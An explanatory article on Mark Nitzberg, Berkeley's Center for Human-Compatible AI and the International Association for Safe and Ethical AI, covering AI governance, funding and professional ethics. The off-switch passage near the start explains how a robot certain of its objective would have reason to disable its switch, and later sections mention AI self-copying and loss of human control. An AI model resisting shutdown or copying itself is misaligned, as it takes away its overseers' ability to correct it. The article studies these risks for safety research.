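# Mark Nitzberg, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

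## Who is Mark Nitzberg, and what did he do at the Center for Human-Compatible AI?

Mark Nitzberg is a computer scientist and the executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on keeping advanced AI safe and under human control. He also became interim executive director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) in October 2024, according to *Mark Nitzberg*, a career listing on The Org. IASEAI is a nonprofit with individual members and affiliated organisations. Nitzberg helped to launch it with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who founded CHAI, and its thinking about AI draws on CHAI's.

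### The centre and the off switch

CHAI opened in August 2016 and received $5.6 million that month from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on AI risk among other causes, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Russell (2023) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that the centre still relies on gifts from independent donors who share its objective, and that it did not hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022. The objective is to turn AI research in general toward "provably beneficial systems", meaning systems that can be shown mathematically to behave well toward people.

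Developers usually build an AI system by giving it a fixed objective and letting it find whatever actions score best. This goes wrong when the objective leaves out something people care about. Zysman and Nitzberg (2020), in *Governing AI*, a paper for the Wilson Center in Washington, give the example of YouTube's recommender, which engineers had tuned to keep viewers watching the next video. Drawing on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, they report that it raised its score in a way no engineer had asked for, by offering ever more extreme versions of whatever a person had started with, such as ultramarathons after jogging and Holocaust denial after Trump rallies.

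CHAI's remedy is to give the machine no fixed objective. Its task is to bring about what a person wants, but it starts out uncertain what that is and has to learn it from what the person says and does. Researchers at the centre call the mathematical version an assistance game. Because the machine may be wrong about what the person wants, it has a reason to let the person stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game*, which they posted in November 2016, three months after the centre opened.

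For example, a household robot might be about to throw out a box of old papers. From what it has observed of its owner, it estimates a 70% chance that she wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she needs something in the box, in which case it is worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value to her is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it shuts itself down, the value is 0. If it instead announces its plan and leaves the off switch within her reach, she lets it carry on if she wants the papers gone and switches it off if she doesn't, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

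The extra 3 comes entirely from the cases in which the robot would have been wrong. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action to the person and she judges it correctly, leaving the choice to her is never worse in expectation than acting or shutting down, because $E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$. The advantage disappears without the uncertainty. A robot that is certain she wants the papers gone expects 10 either way, so any small loss from waiting would be a reason to disable the switch.

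The result leans on the owner knowing her own mind. Suppose she presses the wrong way a fraction $e$ of the time. Deferring to her is then worth 7 − 10$e$, which beats 4 only while $e$ is below 0.3. With these payoffs, in other words, the robot should defer only if she makes mistakes less often than it would. That is a real limit on the idea (think of a small child at the switch), and CHAI researchers took it up soon afterwards, in a May 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues called *Should Robots be Obedient?*

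### From computer vision to Berkeley

Nitzberg's own research was in computer vision. He earned an undergraduate degree in mathematics and music composition at the University of Oregon and a doctorate in computer science at Harvard. According to The Org, his work at Harvard was on "Depth from Overlap", which is how an eye or a computer can tell which object is nearer from the way one covers another. He then spent most of his career at companies. He worked at Viaweb, an early maker of online shop software, was founding chief technology officer of RapidCare and Smartleaf, and was founding chief executive of the Blindsight Corporation, which Amazon bought. He also co-founded Akvo, a consultancy for international development projects. His last job before Berkeley was director of computer vision products at A9, an Amazon subsidiary, according to Simon & Schuster's *Mark Nitzberg*.

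Nitzberg most likely joined CHAI in February 2017, though the only source for that date is a listing on The Org. SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government site, calls him the "founding Executive Director", which is consistent with that date if he was the first person to hold the post. In February 2017 the centre was six months old and had not yet held its first annual workshop, and it did not take on an assistant director until October.

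The executive director of a university centre runs the organisation while the faculty director leads the research. According to The Org, Nitzberg's duties are to oversee operations and strategy and to advise on what AI means for policy. Russell's progress report for the year to April 2023 records that CHAI's students published 32 papers, its staff advised on draft AI rules in the European Union and the United States, and the centre added three postdocs, four affiliated faculty and two graduate students. In October 2022, 51 people from fields including control theory, law and health care attended a weekend workshop in Berkeley to work on a research agenda for provably safe AI.

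### Governing the tools already in use

Little of Nitzberg's early writing for a general audience is about losing control of machines. *Solomon's Code*, which he wrote with Olaf Groth and published in 2018, is about AI's effects on what the publisher calls "human values, trust, and power"; an updated edition came out as *The AI Generation*. In their 2020 paper, Nitzberg and Zysman, a Berkeley political scientist, tell policymakers to leave artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, out of their plans for now. They describe machine learning as statistical inference from past data, and say that it works badly outside that data and does not understand cause and effect, emotion or what matters in a situation. They thought it "fanciful to legislate about something that does not yet exist", and wanted policymakers to focus on facial recognition, autonomous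 weapons and biased algorithms instead.

Zysman and Nitzberg also doubted that regulators could do much by looking inside the software. With deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data, it may not even be logically possible to explain how a system reached a given output. Where explanation is possible, companies will defend their designs as intellectual property, which raises the question of whether a German authority, for example, should have the right to examine a Tesla algorithm. They concluded that reviewing algorithms one at a time would not work, and that governments must also look at the data, the firms that hold it and the outcomes. They thought the rules should mostly differ by field, since a badly targeted shirt advertisement does less damage than a wrong diagnosis. They also did not trust companies to regulate themselves, and cited the Boeing 737 Max crashes as a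 warning.

A journal version, *Algorithms, data, and platforms*, followed in 2022. It likens AI to steam power or electricity and argues that nobody can govern it in isolation from the technology around it. In their summary of the article for the journal's website, Nitzberg and Zysman (2023) recommend rules for each sector and some principles that apply to all sectors. They don't expect worldwide agreement on goals, and recommend that countries with different political systems aim for rules that can work alongside each other.

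### The pause letter, and a quarrel between two fields

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), also asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing clusters, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. An early circulated copy lists Nitzberg as the thirty-second signatory, with his CHAI title, and Russell as the second. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admitted that pranksters had added names before the official release, but it vouched for the names at the top of the list. Nitzberg's signature is very probably genuine, though the evidence for it is a copy and the institute's general assurance.

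Two months later, Nitzberg signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that several leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement, including OpenAI's chief executive.

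The pause letter intensified an old dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. People in AI safety work on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of human control as systems grow more capable. People in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability and social effects, often in systems that police forces, employers or lenders already use. The same person can care about both, but the two groups compete for money and lawmakers' attention, and they disagree about how to describe the technology. The first paper in the letter's reference list is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They replied within days that the letter fed hype about imaginary future machines and ignored the harm companies were already doing to people. The Future of Life Institute answered that it also took discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power seriously, and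 that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". That is true, but a legislature that can pass only one bill still has to choose which problem to address.

Nitzberg is hard to place on either side of this divide. With Zysman he wrote about biased sentencing data, Clearview AI's library of three billion faces and whose garbage gets collected. But his job at CHAI and the two documents he signed in 2023 belong to AI safety.

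### *When Code Isn't Law*

His fullest statement on regulation is an article with Russell and the political scientist Brian Judge, published online in June 2024 and in print in the journal *Policy and Society* as Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025). The title plays on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which Zysman and Nitzberg had relied on in 2020. The phrase means that software can forbid an action as firmly as a statute can, because a programmer writes the prohibition in. The article starts from the fact that nobody has written such a prohibition into a trained neural network.

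Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue in *When Code Isn't Law* that regulators cannot directly analyse, specify or audit a deep-learning system against a rule, because its behaviour comes from training rather than design. Engineers design an aircraft wing to carry a stated load, and an inspector can check the drawings, calculations and finished part against a written standard. The makers of a neural network, by contrast, choose its general shape and a measure of error, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs score well. No component of the network corresponds to a rule such as "give no help with making poisons", so an inspector has no part to check against that rule.

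Testing only partly fills the gap, since testers try the inputs they think of. Russell's progress report gives an example. Programs that play the board game Go had beaten the best humans for years, with no sign of a flaw, when CHAI researchers found a simple strategy that defeated them. The strategy was so silly that no human player would fall for it.

Judge and colleagues still want an expert agency to regulate AI, because legislatures gave aviation and nuclear power to specialist agencies and the arrangement succeeded in both fields. They would change what the agency requires. Such an agency is useful whatever one thinks of neural networks, since a legislature cannot rewrite a statute for every new model, while an agency with engineers on its staff can revise its technical requirements and order a product out of use. Under their proposal, government must contain the risks of today's opaque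 models and also support research into designs whose safety could be proved.

They expect this to take five things. One agency should have authority over AI, so that a general-purpose system is not missed by the separate regulators of banks, medicines and broadcasting. Developers should need a licence, so that the check comes before any harm. They should have to disclose their training data and how they built the model, because the agency can learn little from the finished network. Systems should be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that they stay within stated bounds on every input, not just the tested ones. The agency must also be able to intervene quickly when something still goes wrong.

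Verification is the weakest part of the proposal. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has managed to express "the assistant does no serious harm" as precisely as an engineer can write "the controller never tilts the flap beyond 30 degrees". If a licence depends on such a proof, today's large models cannot get one, and the scheme is in effect a ban. If it does not, the agency is licensing products that it cannot inspect, which is the problem the article opens with. Nitzberg's own earlier work with Zysman adds to the difficulty. They had insisted that declaring an objective is worthless until someone defines it in operational terms, that the definition is a political fight, and that regulating the tool instead of its uses "risks elevating the debate to abstractions that are ultimately empty". A single AI authority would face that risk more than a medical or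 financial regulator does.

The proposal already partly answers these objections. Licences, disclosure and rapid intervention can start without any proofs, and verification could begin with narrow properties that people know how to state. Russell's progress report implies an answer to the charge of a hidden ban, which is that a developer who can show only that a system seems to work has not met the standard or earned permission. This position is consistent, but it has serious drawbacks, and it leaves the agency judging opaque models on weak evidence for as long as provable designs remain a research project.

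Between 2020 and 2024, Nitzberg went from recommending sector-by-sector rules, with AGI set aside, to calling for a pause, and then for licences under a central authority. His view of what AI could do seems to have changed too. In 2020 he and Zysman wrote that AI lacked the context-sensitivity of a toddler or a house pet, while the letter he signed in 2023 described AI systems as "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The institute's staff wrote that letter in consultation with Russell and others, and the institute cautioned that not every signatory agreed with all of it. Over the same period, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and his co-author changed from Zysman, a political economist, to Russell, the founder of CHAI. His doubts about inspecting deep learning from the inside and his distrust of self-regulation did not change.

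There is no sign that Nitzberg changed his mind about the danger of AGI. The 2020 paper qualifies its advice with "at least for now". It sets aside the possibility of an AGI that might threaten society "or worse", but adds that such concerns are part of Nitzberg's professional responsibilities and commitments.

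## How was the association founded, and did Nitzberg leave Berkeley for it?

Nitzberg stayed at Berkeley as executive director of CHAI when he became IASEAI's interim executive director in the autumn of 2024. Biographies from 2025 and 2026 list both posts. The association grew out of a steering committee that Russell began chairing in May 2024, a month before *When Code Isn't Law* was published.

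### From Bletchley Park to a nonprofit

The founding dates come from CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that joined IASEAI as an affiliate and whose executive director, Helen McElhinney, sits on the association's Council. CDAC is well placed to know, but its account is second-hand. The account begins with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments including those of the United States and China signed a joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI. According to CDAC, cooperation between governments then stalled, and the steering committee formed in May 2024 to give civil society around the world a say in how AI develops.

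"Stalled" is debatable, because governments held a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks. But Russell and Nitzberg wanted licences and an agency with the power to stop a product, and no international agreement had come any closer to that.

The committee included people from both sides of the dispute that the pause letter had intensified a year earlier. Its members included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute; Kate Crawford, who writes about the labour and natural resources that go into AI; and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had overseen the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Yoshua Bengio in Canada and Andrew Yao in China, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were also members, as was Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM. The list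 of members doesn't show who attended or who did the drafting.

The association incorporated as a nonprofit in November 2024, which allowed it to receive grants and sign contracts in its own name, as an informal committee normally can't. IASEAI held its first conference in Paris three months later, so the organisers had probably begun work on it before the association legally existed.

### Nitzberg's part and Russell's

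The Org dates Nitzberg's interim post to October 2024, a month before incorporation. No other source gives the month, and career listings are often imprecise, but the date is plausible because someone had to set the organisation up. He also sat on the board and served as secretary-treasurer. In a small nonprofit, the secretary usually keeps the records and the treasurer is responsible for the accounts, so he would have handled much of the administration.

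There is better evidence that he kept his job at Berkeley. In April 2025, six months after he started at IASEAI, the biography that SCAI published in Singapore gave his CHAI post but did not mention the association. *Mark Nitzberg*, a profile on the website of the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists his CHAI title at the top and both titles in the text. The profile is undated, but it links to a report from June 2025 and was still online in July 2026. Nobody appears to have succeeded him in either post by December 2026.

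Much less is known about Nitzberg's part in conceiving the association. CDAC names Russell as chair of the steering committee and does not mention Nitzberg. Russell is also the association's president, and he answered questions at its first online session for members, in January 2026. Nitzberg had run Russell's centre for about seven years by the time the committee formed, and the two had just written an article on regulation together, so he probably helped with the planning. But the documents only show him running the association, a division of labour with Russell much like the one at CHAI.

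### Council, members and affiliates

The board is legally responsible for the association, as in any nonprofit corporation. Its members include Russell, Nitzberg and Amir Banifatemi. Loy Sheflott, the general manager, and Julia Irwin, the interim associate executive director, work under Nitzberg.

The Council develops IASEAI's policies and advises on strategy. Its members are appointed, and CDAC calls the current group the "inaugural Council". It divides its work into community, research, policy and education. McElhinney is on the Community Committee with Rossi, Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face (a company that hosts openly available AI models), Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, and Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance, among others. Mitchell co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, so the Council, like the steering committee before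 it, includes people who had objected to the way AI safety groups talk about the technology.

There are also working groups on single topics, including one McElhinney chairs on people's right to know when AI systems are shaping decisions about them. In her field, that could mean telling a family in a refugee camp that software had ranked their application for aid. The Council narrowed about 50 proposals for 2026 to a set of goals in each of its four areas, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary of the January session.

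IASEAI had 136 affiliates in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments, and more than 2,000 members by the middle of the year, according to CDAC. Stellar Moments also says the affiliates come from over 100 countries, but that would average little more than one affiliate per country, so the figure more likely refers to the individual members.

The affiliates are a mixed group that includes the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, an academic body, and ICT4Peace, a campaigning foundation that has worked for years on autonomous weapons. ICT4Peace took part in the first Paris conference and reports that IASEAI invited it to become an affiliate. Russell had been its guest at a colloquium in Zurich years before, so personal contacts may have helped. The Oxford institute, ICT4Peace and CDAC mention no fee, vote or duty in announcing their affiliation. The number of affiliates, 136, therefore shows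 goodwill rather than endorsement of a policy.

Ordinary members do not seem to have much formal power either. Russell's title in January 2026 was "President pro tempore" (president for the time being), and Nitzberg was still interim after 15 months. Neither CDAC nor Stellar Moments mentions an election. Provisional leaders are normal in a new organisation, but IASEAI may have to settle the matter soon because it is seeking accreditation at the United Nations. Nonprofits usually do this by applying for consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which requires an applicant to have existed for two years, disclose its donors, and give its members effective control over policy through votes or a similar process. IASEAI passed the two-year mark in November 2026.

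### Who pays for it

IASEAI does not accept gifts from companies. Its only large funder known by name is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), a grant notice published five days before the first conference, lists a recommended amount of $1.85 million. A second notice from the institute under the same title (2026), published on 17 July 2026, lists $1.95 million. Both grants are for general support, so IASEAI can decide how to spend the money.

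The grants total $3.8 million, less than the $5.6 million CHAI received in the month it opened. The notices do not give payment dates. If the first grant had to last until the second, it provided about $1.3 million a year, which might cover an annual conference and a handful of staff.

This seems inconsistent with Stellar Moments' report, almost a year after the first grant, that the association "runs entirely on volunteers". Unpaid people may have done the work while the money went on venues, travel and contractors. Or Russell may have been talking about the Council and its committees, and the summary may have applied his remark to everyone. If the phrase is literally true, Nitzberg was working for IASEAI unpaid in January 2026 and his paid job was at Berkeley, which would be one more reason to see the association as an addition to CHAI rather than a replacement for it.

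### Independent of whom?

Because IASEAI bans corporate gifts, a company that sells AI cannot threaten to withdraw a donation when the association calls for licences. People from industry still take part in the association. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, a page about one of the university's partners, describes an "independent nonprofit organization" that connects experts from several fields, including industry. CDAC says that some affiliates come from industry too. Employees of Microsoft and IBM have served on IASEAI's committees, and Luccioni and Mitchell came to the Council from Hugging Face.

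People who work at AI companies are useful to the Council because they know how companies build and test their systems, and can tell the other members when a proposed rule would be easy to evade. Someone who works on ethics at IBM doesn't necessarily take IBM's side, but there is a difficulty when the association takes a position that would cost an employer money. Suppose the Council had to decide whether developers should need a licence before they release a model for anyone to download. Hugging Face's business depends on such models, so its employees would have an interest in the answer, even if they were right about it. The usual remedy is for members to declare the interest and not vote. On a question like that, a voting rule would protect IASEAI's independence more than its rule about gifts does.

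The Future of Life Institute takes a side in the debate over AI, though it is not an AI company. In December 2026 its home page carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and its recent projects included a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and an index that grades AI companies on safety. Its president, Tegmark, was on IASEAI's steering committee. Russell and Nitzberg signed the pause letter almost two years before the institute published its first grant to IASEAI, so there is little reason to think the money bought their opinions.

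The bigger worry is that the association and its funder could come to disagree. General support lets IASEAI decide how to spend the money, but the institute still decides whether to renew the grant. If members wanted the association to focus mostly on the problem of biased hiring software, for example, or to oppose one of the institute's campaigns, its leaders would have to consider the risk of losing next year's funding. The grants could also put off the people who dismissed the pause letter as hype, who may suspect that IASEAI is a safety campaign under another name. IASEAI needs some of them if it is to be an association for AI ethics as well as AI safety.

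When IASEAI has discussed its independence publicly, it has talked about independence from companies. In the January session, Russell contrasted the association with technology firms that have "20 trillion dollars of capital" behind them, and argued that the association's position is closer to what most people think. Stellar Moments calls this independence the association's greatest strength and its clearest vulnerability, since refusing corporate money leaves it unable to match corporate lobbying. Neither point addresses IASEAI's reliance on a single campaigning institute. More donors would reduce that reliance, but members' fees alone could hardly do so, because IASEAI would have to charge each of 2,000 members $975 to raise $1.95 million.

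## Why build an association, and can it work as a professional body?

Russell and the association's affiliates have given four reasons for building it: governments had stopped making progress together, AI's harms cross borders, AI companies can outspend everyone else on lobbying, and a worried public has no organised voice. Nitzberg doesn't seem to have publicly given his own reasons, though his articles show that he distrusts self-regulation by companies.

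### The case for an association

Russell argued for global coordination in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at a panel that IASEAI co-hosted during India's AI summit. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he said that learning to build safe systems is a technical challenge, while making sure that nobody builds unsafe ones is a governance challenge. He thought coordination was essential because the harms, from psychological damage to children to a loss of human control, can start in one country and reach all the others.

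Governments had not stopped cooperating altogether, as the Seoul summit showed. At the same panel Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said that 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports under the code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. But the code is voluntary, like the commitments companies made in Seoul.

According to Stellar Moments, Russell told members in January 2026 that AI companies publicly ask governments for regulation while their lobbyists try to "eviscerate the European AI Act". He blamed venture capitalists for turning the Republican Party, and then the US government, against rules that both parties had been open to before the 2024 election. IASEAI, which depends on grants, could not match the companies' spending on lobbying.

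Russell also thinks competition traps the companies' leaders. According to Fortune (2026), he believes each of them wants to "disarm" but cannot do it "unilaterally", because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove the leader. If he is right, persuading one chief executive at a time would achieve little, and the pressure has to go toward rules that bind every company at once. He may be too generous about their motives, since saying that only a global agreement could slow the company down gives an executive an excuse to carry on.

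Russell pointed to polls showing serious public concern about jobs, children and the building of superintelligent systems, and said that IASEAI should channel this opinion. Others already do this, including the Future of Life Institute, whose statement on superintelligence had over 130,000 signatures by February 2026, according to Digital Watch. IASEAI had several thousand members and almost 200 affiliates by then. It can't match the petition's numbers, but it can offer its members' expertise. In New Delhi, Russell called it a "global, democratic, scientific and professional society".

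### The goals for 2026

The association wants to build a community by recruiting members and setting up regional chapters. It wants research to produce mathematical methods that can guarantee how a system will behave, including ways to state exactly what a user wants. It also wants to help the public understand the risks through education.

The policy goals are the most concrete. IASEAI wants people to have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human, and wants companies to keep conversations with AI private and not train on them. It wants rules against AI systems that make children emotionally dependent, and limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It also wants behavioural red lines, which are things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself, advising on biological weapons or impersonating a person. Developers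 would have to prove before release that their systems comply.

IASEAI is also seeking liaison status with ISO, the international standards body, and accreditation at the UN and UNESCO. An ISO liaison can send experts to working groups and comment on drafts, but cannot vote. ISO's standards are voluntary, but laws and contracts often refer to them, so wording that IASEAI gets into a standard could become binding on companies with no connection to the association.

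Russell would set a different limit for each red line. He suggested that an AI system passing itself off as a human once a month might be acceptable, but that the chance of human extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million per year. Testing could establish only the first limit. If failures happen at random at a steady rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in a test of length $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a tester needs that chance to be under 5%, which takes a test of about $3/\lambda$ without a failure. That is three months for a limit of one failure a month, and 300 million years for a limit of one in 100 million years. Running many copies at once doesn't solve this, because copies of the same model share the same flaws, and malicious users who search for a weakness will find it sooner than it would appear by chance.

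This is why Russell asks for proofs. He compared today's AI companies to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and tells the regulator it can guarantee nothing because it doesn't know how birds work. To enforce the rules, he proposes chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it follows them. Anyone can copy software, but advanced chips need factories and engineers that few companies have, so a small number of manufacturers could apply the check everywhere. However, nobody can yet write such proofs for large models.

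### From liability to insurance

In January, Russell argued hardest for making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, which doesn't require such proofs. Software companies have long used their licence terms to avoid this, and he cited a Microsoft licence that limited the company's liability to $5. He wants strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Companies would then need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures because they would pay the claims.

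Suppose a medical chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. If the company can disclaim liability, spending $500,000 on better testing only loses it money. If the company is liable, its expected cost is $2 million a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. Testing that halved the risk would then cut the premium by about $1 million, twice what the testing cost.

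Russell cites Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. Early household electricity caused frequent fires and electrocutions, so insurers backed a laboratory, founded in 1894, to test electrical products. Russell argued that electricity would have spread much more slowly without the laboratory. It could not ban dangerous products, but its approval mattered because insurers, and later building inspectors, relied on it.

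AI is harder to insure than wiring. Electrical fires were common and similar enough for insurers to estimate the next year's claims, but nobody has a claims record for losing control of an AI system. Liability is better suited to harms like bad medical advice than to extinction, partly because a company can't pay out more than it and its insurers own, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue.

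Russell's other example, the Boeing 737 Max, supports a different argument from the one he was making. Two crashes killed 346 people and, by his estimate, cost about $80 billion. Boeing was already liable for crashes, but that did not stop it from rushing the aircraft to market. The check before sale failed, and that check is the part of aviation law that red lines would copy.

### The rule about executions

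The association has considered going beyond lobbying on autonomous weapons by adopting a principle that would bind its own members. The model is the American Medical Association's rule on executions. Under that rule, doctors "must not participate in a legally authorized execution", whatever they think of the death penalty, because they belong to a profession dedicated to preserving life. A doctor may not give the injection, choose the injection site, monitor the prisoner's heart, give technical advice or even attend as a physician. A doctor may relieve a prisoner's acute suffering beforehand, and may certify the death once someone else has declared it.

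A rule on weapons would need the same detail. An engineer who writes the code that picks a drone's targets is clearly taking part. The case is less clear for someone who publishes a general program for recognising vehicles in photographs and never learns that an arms manufacturer uses it.

The medical rule has very little force of its own. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, explained that the medical association can do no more than expel a doctor who breaks it. Only about 20% of American doctors were members at the time, and an expelled doctor could keep practising, because state medical boards issue the licences. Doctors had helped with executions in almost every state that carried them out, but no board had ever disciplined one for taking part in a lethal injection. Only seven states with the death penalty referred to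 the association's ethical guidelines in their own rules for doctors. Some legislatures had barred boards from acting, or declared that a lethal injection is not the practice of medicine.

In 2007 North Carolina's medical board tried to enforce the rule by warning that doctors who facilitated executions might face discipline, and executions in the state stopped. The prison department sued because state law required a doctor to be present, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board had exceeded its authority. According to American Medical News (2009), the decision overturned the only medical board policy in the country that made breaking the association's rule punishable.

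The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists, had more success. Its *Capital Punishment* records that it wrote the rule into its own standards, effective 15 February 2010. An anaesthesiologist who takes part in a lethal injection can lose their certification. The board doesn't license doctors either, but KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* noted that most hospitals would not employ an anaesthesiologist without its certification.

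IASEAI has nothing comparable to take away. It is open to people in many occupations, so a sociologist or an aid worker could follow a rule on weapons without changing their work, while an engineer at an arms company could avoid the rule by resigning or never joining. No other body could step in as the anaesthesiologists' board did, because people who build AI don't need a licence or certificate.

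Members might also disagree about the rule itself. Some of the doctors Alper cites believe they have a duty to attend executions, because an untrained person may cause terrible pain. An engineer could similarly argue that the army will buy weapons anyway, and that weapons with better software will kill fewer civilians. There is no sign that IASEAI had adopted this or any other binding rule for members by December 2026. Stellar Moments mentions the weapons principle only as a possibility, and CDAC's mid-year description mentions no such rule.

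### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Research on professional ethics in computing gives more reason for doubt, though the two main studies discussed here came out years before IASEAI existed. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) looked at the statements of AI ethics that at least 84 initiatives had published by then. Many resembled the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt thought they would not work as well in AI development, which lacks four things that make the principles work for doctors.

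Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on chatbots, explains that such duties exist where one party could take advantage of another who lacks its expertise. A patient can't tell whether an operation is necessary, so the surgeon must be loyal to the patient. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient, since the developer's employer owes its main duty to shareholders, and a person refused a loan by an AI system may not even be a customer.

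Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and the profession revised its standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The codes of the two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, were short and theoretical by comparison. Developers come from many fields and often don't see the people their work affects.

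Medicine also turns principles into daily practice through ethics committees, case precedents and hospital policies. AI has principles but few such ways to apply them, and people who agree on a word like "fairness" can disagree about what it requires. In January, Russell gave the example of life insurance, where some countries let insurers charge men and women of the same age and health different prices and others forbid it as unfair. Members of an international association could easily endorse fairness and still disagree about whether this pricing is fair.

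AI development most obviously lacks a way to hold people to account. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise, while the ACM and the IEEE, like IASEAI, can at most expel a member. Mittelstadt cited a review of earlier studies which found that simply having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that a code makes a difference only when it is part of an organisation's culture and someone enforces it.

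Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. He also warned that codes for individuals draw attention to bad employees and away from bad business models. That is a serious problem for a rule that binds only IASEAI's members, since an engineer rarely decides what the company sells. Some of his argument is out of date, because he complained in 2019 that no unified framework existed, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. But the Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them, and does not make software development a licensed profession.

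### Does a code change what developers do?

In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this question directly with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They asked each participant to imagine being the new lead developer at a fictional company. About half learned that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that it followed the ACM's code and saw a short version, with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from real cases, and for each chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

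Seeing the ACM's code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cut their emissions only during inspections. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that the ACM's effort to keep the code up to date was still admirable, but that the team had found no effect on decisions.

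The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 30 percentage points or more on a single question, and the threshold was higher after correcting for the 11 questions asked. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one particular option, compared with 50% of the others, and even that gap was not statistically significant. Participants were also only saying what they would do, with no boss, deadline or penalty to consider. Some earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

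Knowing about a real scandal did seem to matter. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 did. These students may have differed in other ways, since the researchers didn't choose who would know the story. Still, the result suggests that IASEAI might influence developers more by teaching them about real disasters than by sending them a list of principles.

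### Working without a licence

An association that controls no one's licence can still have influence by writing a rule clear enough for a more powerful body to adopt, as the anaesthesiologists' board adopted the rule on executions. For AI, that body might be an insurer, a government department buying software, or a legislature. The right to know when you are dealing with an AI system is a good candidate because a tester can easily check it by asking a chatbot whether it is human. The EU's AI Act already contains a duty to tell people this. Red lines are much harder, since no buyer or insurer can yet verify that a large model will never cross them.

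A professional body can also speak in public with its members' authority. The American Medical Association's *AMA to Supreme Court* describes a brief in which the association told the justices that medicine should have no part in executions. It did not need to discipline anyone to do this. IASEAI can use its scientists' reputations in the same way if lawmakers see it as independent of both its funders and the companies.

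A code may also help an employee who already wants to refuse, because they can point to a published rule instead of a private objection. McNamara and colleagues list this among the benefits earlier researchers found in codes. In February 2006 two anaesthesiologists withdrew from a California execution on ethical grounds hours before it was due, and the state had to call it off. They were hard to replace because a court had asked for people with their training. An arms manufacturer whose engineer refuses to work on a weapon can usually hire another, and the replacement doesn't have to belong to any profession.

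## What did the Paris conferences do, and how was the association received?

IASEAI has made its case most visibly at two conferences in Paris. The first was on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before government leaders met there for the AI Action Summit, and the second was in February 2026. Most people who wrote about attending the first conference approved of it, but the governments at the summit did little of what IASEAI had asked for.

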